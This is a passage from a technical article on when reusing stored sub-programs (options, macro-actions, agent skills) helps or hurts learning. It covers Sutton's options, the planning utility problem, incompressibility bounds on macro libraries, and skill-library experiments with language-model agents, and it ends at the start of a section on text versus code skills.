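# Reusing learned sub-programs across tasks: when it helps and when it fails

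## What a sub-program is and how reuse could help

Reusing a sub-program means storing a piece of the solution to one task and calling it by name in the solution to another. Programmers do this when they import a library. A learning system can do it by solving some tasks, keeping the pieces that look useful, and building its next solutions partly out of them. The idea dates back to robot planning in the early 1970s and is now used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward), program synthesis (software that writes programs from examples of what they should do), and work on language-model agents (language models that act by calling software tools). With a library, some systems solve problems they could not otherwise solve in a reasonable time, but others do worse than they would without one.

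### Tasks, rewards and policies

A robot might work in a row of rooms on a grid. Every room except the last has a door in its east wall, and the door's position along the wall varies from room to room. On each turn the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west. In one task it must fetch a key from the third room, and in another a marker from the fourth. It fetches an object by stepping onto the object's cell.

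Reinforcement learning treats such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Here, a state is the robot's cell and the positions of walls, doors and objects. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state when the robot takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward is a number the robot receives after each step, which in the key task is 1 for stepping onto the key and 0 otherwise.

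A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where $r_1$ is the reward after the first step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for reaching a key is worth about 0.31 on the twelfth move and about 0.14 on the twentieth, so the best policy takes the shorter route. A flat policy picks only single moves, and the flat baseline in an experiment is the same learner without sub-programs.

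### Four forms of sub-program

Whether its goal is the key or the marker, the robot has to cross a room to the east door twice. There are several ways to store this behaviour.

The simplest kind of sub-program is a macro-action, a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't change with the situation once it has started. "East, east, north, east, east" takes the robot from one particular cell to the door of the first room, but from the cell below, the same five moves end against the wall.

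An option has a policy of its own in place of the list. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the term and defined an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ gives the action to take in each state while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state the robot arrives in, the probability that the option stops there. For the robot:

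```
walk_to_next_door
    may start in:  any cell of a room with an east door,
                   or the doorway leading into that room
    repeat
        move one cell along the shortest free path to the east door
    until the robot stands in a doorway
```

The first clause is $I$, the loop body is $\pi$, and $\beta$ is 1 in doorways and 0 everywhere else. The stopping test comes after a move, so a robot already in one doorway can call the option again and walk on to the next. Unlike the macro-action, the option works from any cell of the room, and it recovers if a wheel slips. But if a crate blocks the doorway, this version never stops. This is one reason Sutton and colleagues also allow options that depend on everything since they started, including the number of steps taken, so that an option can, for example, stop after fifty steps.

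The high-level policy picks an option based on the current state. The option runs until it stops, and the high-level policy then picks again from the new state. A single move counts as an option that lasts one step, so the high-level policy can mix short and long options. To reach the key, it might choose the door option twice and then two single moves.

A function with parameters is a stored piece of code with blanks that the caller fills in:

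```
fetch(object)
    repeat  walk_to_next_door
    until the robot stands at the door of the object's room
    walk to the object's cell
```

One function with a parameter for the object covers both `fetch(key)` and `fetch(marker)`. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson used the same idea in 1972. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, they took plans that the robot planner STRIPS had already found and replaced the constants with parameters, so that STRIPS could use a whole plan as one action in a later problem.

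The remaining form is a written note. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that save what they learned from earlier tasks either as a Python function or as a text that lists the procedure and the quirks of the environment. The robot's note might read: "Go through the east doors one at a time. They are not at the same height, so check before you walk." The language model reads the note and chooses every move itself, rather than executing the note as code. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) contrasts this with a subagent, where a separate policy receives the same instructions, works in its own context and returns only its answer. A subagent is therefore closer to an option than a note is.

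Papers on reinforcement learning and on agents call all of these "skills", and call the set a system keeps a "library". In *SoK*, a survey of skills for language-model agents, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four components: a test for when it applies, a policy, a test for when it has finished, and a callable interface with a name, inputs and outputs. They map the first three directly onto the option. They add the interface, which options lack because the high-level policy in reinforcement learning selects them implicitly and never has to call them by name.

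Hierarchical reinforcement learning and program synthesis both arrived at reusable sub-programs, but to solve different problems. In reinforcement learning, an agent had too many small decisions to learn. *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1994) gave a learner four tasks in a three-room grid and had it search for partial policies that several tasks could share. The search minimised lost performance plus a penalty on the number of bytes needed to write all the policies down, and the two skills it found led to the two doors. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) described policies as small machines with "call" states that run another machine as a subroutine. In program synthesis, useful programs were too long for any search to find. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) solves a batch of small programming tasks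 and then adds to its library the fragments that most shorten its solutions, a step now called library learning. This is the principle Thrun and Schwartz used, applied to code instead of action tables. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, makes the overlap explicit. It matches the parts of an option, the field's term for a reusable skill, with the pre-condition, command and post-condition that computer scientists use to reason about whether a program is correct.

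### What "helps" can mean

Claims that reuse helps run together at least four different results, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The most common claim for reuse is that it helps the learner master a new task faster. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists several ways to measure this, including the score at the start of the new task, the total reward over training, and the time needed to reach a chosen threshold. It also points out that the result depends on whether training on the earlier task is counted. Suppose the robot learns the key task in 1,000 attempts and then, with `walk_to_next_door` in its library, learns the marker task in 200. Without the library, the marker task would have taken 900. If the robot needed to learn the key task anyway, reuse saved 700 attempts. If the key task was only practice for the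 marker task, reuse took 300 more attempts than learning the marker task directly. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods in their survey were evaluated without counting the practice attempts.

Reusing sub-programs can speed up learning but lower the final score, even within one experiment. Sutton and colleagues gave a learner in a four-room grid ready-made options for walking to the hallways. It reached the goal much sooner than a learner with only single moves, even on the first attempt. But when they put the goal in the middle of a room and let the learner use only the hallway options, it did worse in the long run than the other learners, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between two hallways.

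Reuse could also let a learner succeed on a new task with no further training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "zero-shot" only for tests that allow no extra training in the test environments and no data from them. A typical case is Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, where the learner trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on levels from the full range. The agents that Feng and colleagues studied come close to this setting, because each agent's store of skills grows from task to task while its language model stays the same.

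In Procgen, the training and test levels come from the same generator. It is a stronger claim that a sub-program stays correct out-of-distribution, meaning in conditions outside the training range. Suppose a robot is trained in rooms seven cells wide and tested in rooms thirty cells wide. The pseudocode above still works, because "the shortest free path to the east door" means the same thing in a big room. A neural network that has learned "about four steps east, then look for the gap" probably does not. Both are options with the same name and stopping rule, so storing a behaviour as a sub-program does not by itself make it general. Ellis and colleagues argue that programs written in symbols tend to extrapolate, whereas purely statistical learners interpolate. Their argument concerns the code inside the sub-program and is separate from the argument for having a library.

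Any of these effects can also be negative, and Taylor and Stone call it negative transfer when earlier learning hurts. When Feng and colleagues had agents write one skill for each whole task, the agents' average success was lower than without memory, by 1.2 points when the skills were written notes and 4.1 points when they were code.

### Why the gain is not automatic

In a fully observed Markov decision process, the current state contains all the information needed to choose the next action. A flat policy can therefore specify the best action in every state, and no set of options can beat it. Sutton and colleagues concede in passing that "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions". This argument depends on full observation. A robot that cannot tell which rooms it has already searched needs memory, and being partway through a particular sub-program provides some.

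With full observation, hierarchy can match the best flat policy or do worse. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks. Opening it takes an unusual push and jiggle, which a policy over raw motor commands could learn but a rigid, stored door-opening skill cannot produce. So sub-programs can help only by making a good policy easier to find, or by making what the learner finds transfer better to the next task.

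A sub-program can make search easier by shortening the solution. Suppose the key is twelve moves away: five to the first door, five to the second, and two more to the key. A robot that picks at random among four moves follows that route about once in 17 million tries ($4^{12}$). With `walk_to_next_door` as a fifth choice, the route takes only four choices and comes up about once in 625 tries ($5^4$). Other routes to the key improve both odds, but the gap remains enormous. Ellis and colleagues say that the difficulty of program search grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, and that a library reduces the depth but adds some breadth. Their system took less than ten minutes to find a list-sorting program made of five calls to library functions. The same program in the starting language has 32 calls, and they estimate that brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find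 it.

Planning benefits in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues tested this in their four rooms with a standard planning method that starts at the goal and works out the value of nearby states, pass by pass. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per pass. With the hallway options, they spread by a whole room per pass, and the planner had an optimal policy for the entire grid after two passes. Sutton and colleagues note that this example was favorable because the goal was a hallway. When the goal was inside a room and the planner could use both single moves and options, good values covered the grid by the fourth pass.

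Skills seem to help mostly with exploration, which means finding a reward for the first time. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) suggests that, in environments without randomness where the only reward is for reaching the goal, skills help a learner find rewards more than they help it learn from experience it already has. The paper also proves that adding macro-actions makes exploration harder in some environments and learning from experience harder in some, in part because every added action is one more thing to try in every state. It notes that most of the well-known successes of reinforcement learning, such as above-human scores on all the Atari games and AlphaTensor's faster matrix multiplication, did not use skills.

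Better transfer to new tasks is harder to quantify. A flat policy stored as a table has no entry for a room the robot has never seen, and a flat neural network may or may not perform well there. A door-walking option can be reused there unchanged if it depends only on the door's position relative to the robot, but the high-level policy still has to learn when to call it.

However, a learner must first find the sub-programs, and this can be slow. In the experiments of Thrun and Schwartz, finding useful skills took up to ten times as long as finding near-optimal policies for the tasks directly. Klissarov and colleagues call it a common pitfall of the field that discovering a problem's structure can take more data and computation than a flat learner needs to solve the problem. The extra learning isn't worthwhile for a robot that will only ever fetch one key, but it might be for a robot with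 hundreds of errands in similar rooms, if those errands have parts in common.

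## Deciding whether a family of tasks can repay a library

A stored sub-program adds work to every task, including tasks where it is no use. With `walk_to_next_door` in its library, the robot has five choices at each step instead of four, even when the object is in the next cell. The work the sub-program saves on errands that cross a room has to outweigh the work it adds across all errands. Builders of planning programs ran into this trade-off in the 1980s. A similar trade-off arises in reinforcement learning, and a builder can partly calculate it in advance.

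### The utility problem

A planning program searches for a sequence of operators (actions with stated preconditions and effects) that turns a starting situation into a goal. In the 1980s, several of these programs began to store macro-operators, the planning field's name for macro-actions, from successful plans. This helped a lot on some problems. *Macro-Operators* (1985) applied the technique to Rubik's Cube, where fixing one piece tends to disturb the pieces already in place and other general-purpose search methods fail.

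On other problems the stored material slowed the planner down. Steven Minton wrote in 1985 that a planner that keeps everything "gradually becomes swamped by the knowledge it has acquired" and can end up slower than one that never learns. His own planner, MORRIS, kept a piece of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a hard subproblem. *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) compares MORRIS with a less selective system.

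Dyer (1994), in *Searching for Plans Using a Hierarchy of Learned Macros and Selective Reuse*, gives three causes for the slowdown:

- The planner spends time finding a suitable macro in the library.
- Each extra operator widens the search at every decision.
- A macro is a large step, so a wrong one leaves more work to undo than a wrong single move does.

Researchers named the resulting loss the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes two forms of it. A single learned rule can take so much computation to check that it slows the system by itself, or many rules that each take little computation can slow it together.

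Minton's best-known work on the problem used PRODIGY, a general-purpose planner. After each solved problem, its learning component, PRODIGY/EBL, used the domain's definitions to explain why a choice had succeeded, failed or undone an earlier goal, and turned that explanation into a control rule. For example, when stacking blocks, a planner that still has to put X on Y and Y on Z should put Y on Z first, because otherwise it will have to take X off again.

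A control rule is a different thing from a sub-program. It narrows the choice at each decision, while a macro reduces the number of decisions. But the bill comes in the same way, since the planner has to check at each decision whether the rule applies. Chaudhry and Holder, in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, give Minton's formula for whether a rule is worth keeping:

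$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency}) - \text{average match cost}$$

The average savings are the mean search time that a rule saves when it applies. The application frequency is the probability that it applies when checked, and the match cost is the average time a check takes. Suppose a rule saves 400 milliseconds when it applies, applies on one check in twenty, and takes 30 milliseconds to check. Its utility is $400 \times 0.05 - 30 = -10$ milliseconds per check, so it slows the planner down overall, even though it is correct and sometimes saves a lot of time.

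PRODIGY first estimated a rule's savings from the problem that produced it, then tracked the rule's costs and benefits on later problems and dropped it if its utility turned negative. Zito-Wolf (1991, *Book Review*), reviewing Minton's 1988 book, reports that only about 20% of the rules survived. With those rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster in all three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), close to the speedup from hand-written rules. The learned rules also outperformed stored macros in two of the three domains. However, a rule that removes options at every decision should help more as problems get longer, and Zito-Wolf could not find that pattern clearly in the data.

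Chaudhry and Holder's experiments suggest that, before learning any rules, a builder can judge whether they are likely to help by checking how many real choices the tasks contain. They built artificial domains of 24 rules each and counted how many pattern matches a problem solver needed as it learned control rules from up to 16 training problems. In the first domain, every goal matched exactly one rule, so there was nothing to choose between, and each new control rule only added matches. In the second, 18 of the 24 rules were the only match for their goal, and learning still increased the number of matches overall. In the third, only 6 were, and the number of matches fell below its starting level, then climbed again as control rules accumulated. Across their experiments, the low point came after fewer than five training problems.

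### The same puzzle, written down differently

Whether a library helps depends on how the tasks are described to the planner as well as on the tasks themselves. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) traced PRODIGY's success to explanations that are not recursive. An explanation is recursive if explaining one fact requires another fact of the same kind. For example, a block can be cleared if the block above it can be cleared, and so on up the tower. A rule learned from such an explanation of a tower of three fits only towers of three. It rarely applies and takes long to check, so it does badly on both sides of Minton's formula.

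Whether explanations are recursive depends on how the operators are written. Etzioni (1993), in *A Structural Theory of Explanation-Based Learning*, describes a case in which PRODIGY/EBL speeds up the planner on the standard block-stacking domain but slows it down on a version that has the same blocks and goals plus one added macro-operator.

Etzioni also wrote STATIC, a program that derives control rules from a domain's definitions alone, without solving any training problems. It matched PRODIGY/EBL in each of Minton's domains. In a later comparison, Etzioni (1991), in *STATIC*, reported that the program produced its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY/EBL and gave PRODIGY up to three times the speedup. A system did not need experience to get the benefit in those domains, so analyzing the definitions is a baseline worth trying wherever definitions exist.

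Etzioni's criterion is weaker as a test for single rules. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, built a version of PRODIGY/EBL that kept only rules from non-recursive explanations, and it did worst in all three of their domains. The best rules were non-recursive, but so were many harmful ones. In one domain no control rule seemed to help, and a single non-recursive rule caused most of the slowdown. Gratch and DeJong also found that Minton's own procedure could leave the planner up to ten times slower than before. His formula was sound, but the procedure estimated savings from one example and treated rules as if they didn't affect one another.

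### Two measures of difficulty

A planner needs computing time to handle an extra rule, whereas a reinforcement learner needs experience to handle an extra action. Li and colleagues worked out how much experience this takes in deterministic environments with a finite number of actions and a reward only for reaching the goal. A solution to a state is a sequence of actions that leads from it to the goal. The learner starts each attempt in a state drawn from a distribution $p$, so $p$ represents the family of tasks.

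Their first measure, learning difficulty, estimates how much experience the learner needs once it has already found rewards:

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A| \times \text{mean length of the shortest solution}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the mean is over starting states drawn from $p$. The reasoning comes from how Sutton and colleagues planned in passes over their four rooms. Each pass tries every action in every state, and a state twelve moves from the goal gets its correct value on the twelfth pass, so the total work grows with the number of actions times the length of the solution.

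The second measure, exploration difficulty, estimates how hard it is to reach the goal for the first time by acting at random:

$$J_{\text{explore}} = \text{mean of } -\log q(s), \qquad q(s) = \sum_{\sigma \text{ solves } s} \left(\frac{1-\delta}{|A|}\right)^{|\sigma|}$$

The quantity $q(s)$ is the probability that a random attempt from state $s$ succeeds. The sum runs over all solutions $\sigma$, $|\sigma|$ is the number of actions in $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the attempt ends before any given step. A state with $q = 0.001$ takes about 1,000 attempts on average to solve.

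Adding skills changes both measures in two ways: solutions get shorter and $|A|$ gets larger.

### A break-even calculation

Take errands whose shortest solution is 12 moves long, with the robot's four basic moves. Learning difficulty is $4 \times 12 = 48$. Now store one macro-action of four moves, say "east, east, east, east", and suppose it fits once into the solutions of a share $p$ of the errands. (From here on, $p$ stands for this share.) Where it fits, one choice replaces four, so the solution shrinks from 12 choices to 9. The average length is $12 - 3p$, and the robot now has five actions:

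$$J_{\text{learn}} = 5 \times (12 - 3p)$$

This is below 48 only if $p$ is above 0.8. Even if the macro fits every errand, learning difficulty falls only to 45, a 6% reduction.

The requirement is less strict for exploration. With $\delta = 0$ and counting only the shortest solution, $-\log q$ is the solution length times the logarithm of the number of actions. This is $12 \ln 4 \approx 16.6$ without the macro and $(12 - 3p)\ln 5$ with it, so the macro reduces $-\log q$ when $p$ exceeds about 0.55.

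The thresholds differ because the extra action enters the two formulas differently. Learning from experience means trying each action in each state, so going from four actions to five makes each pass 25% longer, and solutions must be 20% shorter to compensate. The exploration formula uses the logarithm of the number of actions, which rises by 16% from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 5$, so solutions need to be only 14% shorter.

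The same arithmetic works for larger libraries. If the builder adds $n$ macros to $|A|$ basic actions, and solutions used to have average length $L$, the macros must save more than $nL/(|A|+n)$ choices per task to make learning easier. To make exploration easier they must save more than $L\,(1 - \ln|A| / \ln(|A|+n))$. For solutions of 12 moves:

| Basic actions | Macros added | Choices to save per task, learning | Choices to save per task, exploration |
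|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 10 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

A four-move macro replaces four choices with one, which saves three. At most three of these macros fit into a 12-move solution, so they can save at most nine choices. A robot with four moves and ten such macros would therefore learn more easily only if almost every solution consisted entirely of macros. With 18 basic actions, the same ten macros have to save only half as much, because adding one option to 18 makes little difference to the learner.

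The exploration column averages logarithms, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the number of attempts. This hides how unevenly the macro affects the errands. The robot finds the shortest solution in about 8.6 times fewer random attempts when the macro fits an errand, but needs about 14.6 times more when it doesn't. If the builder cares about the ordinary average of attempts, a single macro helps only when $p$ is above about 0.94.

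Li and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a learner in one environment solves the easy starting states first, and what it learns there helps with the hard ones. In their tests, the arithmetic mean predicted learning time no better than the geometric mean, except in three comparisons, all from the same puzzle. When tasks share nothing but the library, solving one doesn't help with the next, so the stricter threshold is probably safer.

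### How much any library could gain

The break-even calculation judges one macro at a time. Li and colleagues also asked what the best possible set could do, and their answer depends on how much the solutions have in common. They call the measure incompressibility. In rough form it is

$$\text{incompressibility} \approx \frac{\text{bits needed to say which starting state was drawn}}{\text{bits needed to write out its shortest solution in basic actions}}$$

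The numerator is the entropy $H[p]$ of the starting distribution, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 equally likely errands. The denominator is 24 bits for 12 moves, each chosen from four options. The ratio is 0.42, so the written-out solutions contain a lot of repetition that shorter descriptions could remove. If each of the 17 million possible 12-move sequences solved a different errand, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no repetition to remove.

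The exact definition also charges for marking where a solution ends:

$$\text{IC} = \sup_{0<\varepsilon<1} \frac{H[p] - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\mathbb{E}[d]\,\log\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is the mean length of the shortest solution and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed chance that a solution ends after any given step. The correction matters when solutions are short. For the two cases above it gives 0.29 and 0.81.

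The main theorem bounds what skills can gain. Write $A_0$ for the basic actions and $A_+$ for the basic actions plus the skills. For macros, in an environment where no action sequence solves two different states, it becomes

$$\frac{J_{\text{learn}} \text{ with macros}}{J_{\text{learn}} \text{ without}} \;\ge\; \frac{|A_+| \log |A_0|}{|A_0| \log |A_+|} \times \text{IC}$$

This follows from a counting argument. If no sequence solves two states, $N$ starting states need $N$ different solutions. In an alphabet of $|A_+|$ symbols, those solutions have an average length of roughly $\log N / \log |A_+|$ or more. Adding macros enlarges the alphabet, but solutions can shrink only in proportion to the logarithm of its size, while the difficulty of learning grows in proportion to the size itself.

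For the 1,000 errands, one macro makes the first factor 1.08, so learning difficulty can't fall below about 31% of its old value. That floor rises to 53% with ten macros and reaches 100% at about 30. With more macros than that, the family becomes harder to learn however well they are chosen, and a hundred would raise the difficulty to at least about 225% of its old value.

### When every set of macros makes things worse

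If the solutions have little enough in common, the floor is above 100% from the very first macro. Li and colleagues show that this happens whenever

$$1 - \text{IC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{|A_0|+1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln|A_0|}\right)$$

With four actions, the right-hand side is 0.056, so every set of macros raises learning difficulty once incompressibility exceeds about 0.94. With 18 actions, the threshold is about 0.97. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may be no macro that helps even below the threshold.

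The requirement that no sequence solves two states is strong. Rubik's Cube meets it because every turn can be undone, but the robot's grid does not. A robot already against the east wall stays put when it tries to move east, so "east, north" can lead to the same cell from two different starting cells. Li and colleagues give a version of the bound for such environments, which treats states that can share a solution as one. This lowers the incompressibility, so macros may help more.

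Options get around the limit in the same way. A macro always unfolds into the same moves, so two states that needed different solutions before macros were added still need different solutions afterwards. An option's moves depend on the state, so one sequence of options can solve many states. For example, "next door, next door, north, north" may reach the key from every cell of the first room, where a solution in basic moves or macros would differ from cell to cell. The general theorem therefore uses the incompressibility measured after merging all states that share a solution once the skills are added, and with good options this value can be far lower. At the extreme, one skill that solves every state reduces learning difficulty to $|A_0| + 1$, or 5 for the robot. That skill would be a complete policy for the whole family, and the measure does not count the work of learning it.

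The corresponding bound for exploration has no penalty for library size, so by itself it never rules out a gain. Li and colleagues still found environments where every set of macros makes exploration harder. In these environments, every action sequence solves some state, all solutions to a given state have the same length, and among states with solutions of equal length, the learner starts in each one about as often as random actions would solve it. Random actions therefore already try sequences in the right proportions, and adding a macro shifts attempts towards the sequences that contain it and away from the rest. With four actions and one macro, the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed rises by at least 17%.

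By contrast, another result shows that some environments have a set of skills that makes learning from experience harder but exploration easier. The proof uses a huge number of skills built around the solutions of individual states, so it doesn't show how to find useful ones. But the result fits the experimental evidence that hierarchy helps mainly with exploration.

### Tests on two grids and two puzzles

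Li and colleagues checked the measures on four environments:

- a 4 × 12 grid with one starting cell and a cliff along the bottom edge
- a 10 × 10 grid with walls, where the agent must pick up two objects in order
- the 8-puzzle, with sliding tiles
- the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, with three possible turns

Each environment came in 32 versions. One had only the basic actions. A second added macros chosen by LEMMA, an algorithm that looks for macros that shorten known solutions enough to justify the larger set of actions. Program synthesis uses the same compression idea to find functions. Five more versions used variations on LEMMA's choice, and 25 added random sets of one to five macros. Four learning algorithms then trained on these versions: Q-learning, value iteration, REINFORCE and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning.

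The predictor of how many steps each algorithm needed to learn the task was a weighted average of learning difficulty and the exponential of exploration difficulty. Of the 24 correlations between this average and the number of steps, 19 were above 0.7, and most of those on the cliff grid were about 0.95. The other five all came from the 8-puzzle, and the lowest was 0.40.

These numbers somewhat overstate the evidence for the theory. Li and colleagues chose the weight that gave the highest correlation and left out runs that had not finished learning after 100 million steps, some of which may have failed because of a bad set of macros. The measures also explain differences between versions of one environment, but the test did not use them to choose a library for a new environment.

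The experiment also showed that poor macros can do a lot of harm. When Li and colleagues drew random macros for the cliff grid with equal probability for each direction, several sets made the agent drift left or down, away from the goal, and it almost never found a reward. To get usable data, they had to make moves towards the goal more likely. Even then, the number of steps needed to learn the task varied by seven orders of magnitude between sets of macros.

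LEMMA chose no macros for the Rubik's Cube, although macros had succeeded on the cube in 1985. The results differ because of how a program picks which macro to use. The 1985 program used a table to look up the right macro for each piece's position, so having many macros did not make choosing one harder. But a reinforcement learner has to discover which macro to use in each state.

The last test replaced macros with options, which an existing method called LOVE learned automatically. The table gives the number of steps needed to learn with the options, divided by the number needed without them:

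| Environment | Incompressibility | Steps with options ÷ steps without |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Two-object grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.19 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

On the two grids, options cut the experience needed by a factor of thousands or more. On the two puzzles they saved perhaps a third, and the difference between the puzzles is well within the error. Li and colleagues recorded the ratio as 1 whenever options failed to help, so the table cannot show harm, and the true averages for the puzzles may be worse. Four environments are also too few to establish a trend. The contrast between the grids and the puzzles is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the rankings within each pair are unreliable. The experiments do not test the result that all macros hurt, because none of the four environments is incompressible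 enough for that result to apply.

### From one environment to a stream of tasks

The theory assumes that actions, like the turns of a cube, have deterministic outcomes. Li and colleagues show that the main bound still holds with random outcomes if it uses a weighted average over several short solutions that succeed with some probability, instead of the length of the shortest solution. They call this extension preliminary and ran no experiments on it. The theory also covers only rewards for reaching a goal. A robot that gets a small reward for each step in the right direction needs less help with exploration, so a library would help it less.

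For someone building a library, the harder assumption is that there is one environment with a fixed distribution of starting states. Different errands can count as one environment if the state records which errand the robot is on. But the calculation needs the share of future errands that a macro will serve, which nobody knows at the start of a stream of tasks. The early planning work had the same difficulty. Chaudhry and Holder warn that control knowledge that speeds up one set of problems can slow down another with a different mix. Estimating the share from the solutions that supplied the macro will also give too high a figure, since the macro fits those solutions by construction. It is better to count how often the macro would have fitted into solutions that were not used to choose it.

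Computing the measures exactly also requires shortest solutions for every starting state, which limited Li and colleagues to environments with roughly ten million starting states or fewer. For larger problems, they suggest estimating incompressibility from a sample of solved tasks.

The measures also depend on the number of actions, and one sub-program can add several. A macro adds one, but in a building with ten objects, `fetch(object)` gives the learner ten new choices in every state, so it belongs in the same row of the break-even table as ten macros.

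## Choosing the size, form and inputs of a sub-program

The break-even calculation assumes the sub-program already exists, but a builder first has to extract it from a longer solution. The builder chooses how much of a task it covers, whether to write it as code or text, and what information it gets when it runs. Most of the evidence on size and form comes from language-model agents, while work on inputs began in reinforcement learning and planning.

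### How much of a task to store

A longer sub-program saves more decisions each time it fits, but it fits fewer tasks. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two extremes for options. A library of one-step options needs a separate option for every distinct situation, so the high-level policy makes as many decisions as before, with more choices at each one. An option that covers a whole task is unlikely to fit another task.

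Feng and colleagues compared two sizes of sub-program in language-model agents. In one example, an agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in an online shopping cart. When it wrote one function for the whole task, the function's default input was that product. When it wrote a function for each part of the task (logging in, filtering the cart and placing the order), none of the three was specific to benches.

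The experiment used two agents built on the same language model. The whole-task agent worked in a single conversation of up to 50 steps and wrote one skill at the end. The subtask agent used a planner to propose the next subtask, an executor to carry it out and a summariser to condense the outcome for the planner. It wrote one skill after each subtask and was limited to 15 subtasks and 50 steps in total. Before each task or subtask, the system retrieved up to five stored skills with similar descriptions and added them to the agent's context.

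The tasks came from three benchmarks: AppWorld (417 tasks across nine simulated apps, which the agent operates through Python), OfficeBench (300 tasks with email, documents and spreadsheets) and KramaBench (92 data-science questions about real files). Feng and colleagues ran ten open-weight models, from 4 to 235 billion parameters, and one commercial model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. The table gives average success in percent over all eleven:

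| Benchmark | Whole-task agent, no skills | Text | Code | Subtask agent, no skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 10.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| OfficeBench | 27.0 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| KramaBench | 29.0 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 31.9 |
| All three | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered the average on every benchmark. Subtask skills raised it everywhere except on KramaBench, where code skills lost 1.4 points.

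Even without a library, working by subtasks raised average success from 22.1% to 24.8%, a larger gain than either kind of subtask skill then added. It also used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task, depending on the model. With equal compute, the whole-task agent did better on small budgets and the subtask agent did better on moderate and large ones.

The subtask agent searches its library several times per task, so it might have gained only because it saw more skills. Feng and colleagues checked this with two of the models by giving the whole-task agent two or three of the subtask agent's skills per task, about as many as it normally got from its own library. The whole-task agent scored 9.9 points higher on average with these skills than with its own. Compared with the same agent without skills, it scored 12.4 points higher on AppWorld and about the same on the other two benchmarks.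 So a large part of the effect comes from the skills themselves.

The 1.9-point gain from subtask text skills is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores with and without them overlap. But the effect seems repeatable. When Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order, subtask text skills raised scores by 3.6 points, compared with 3.8 in the first run, and whole-task text skills lowered them by 1.6 points, compared with 1.3.

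Whole-task skills helped mainly where an agent did very badly without them. The largest Qwen3 model, working as a whole-task agent, solved 7.4% of AppWorld tasks with no skills and 18.0% with text skills. The libraries weren't filtered for quality. Agents wrote skills after both failures and successes, and 75–83% of the skills came from failed tasks. That share was similar for both sizes of skill, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but filtering the library might improve results at either size.

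### Choosing the size at the time of use

A builder can also store a skill at several sizes and choose between them later. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) arranges skills in four levels: policies that pick an overall approach, strategies, step-by-step procedures, and single actions. When a stored skill fits a new task only in part, a verifier works down from the top level and accepts each piece, splits it into smaller pieces, has it rewritten for the current task, or skips it. The agent sees only the accepted and rewritten pieces.

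Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on MuLocbench, where an agent has to find the code that a bug report is about. With SkillLens, the agent's top-ranked function was correct in 43.68% of cases, compared with 37.37% without skills. Rewriting the whole partly matching skill raised this slightly, to 45.79%, but used 78 million tokens while refining the library, compared with 16 million for SkillLens. SkillLens did better when a correct function anywhere in the top three, five or ten counted. Choosing the size therefore mostly saved tokens in this test.

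On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Yu and colleagues report that success rose from 45.00% to 51.31%. But their success rates by task type imply 70 successes in 140 tasks, or 50.0%. The same calculation reproduces their totals for the other three methods exactly. The gain is then seven tasks out of 140, too few to say much about the method.

### Text or code

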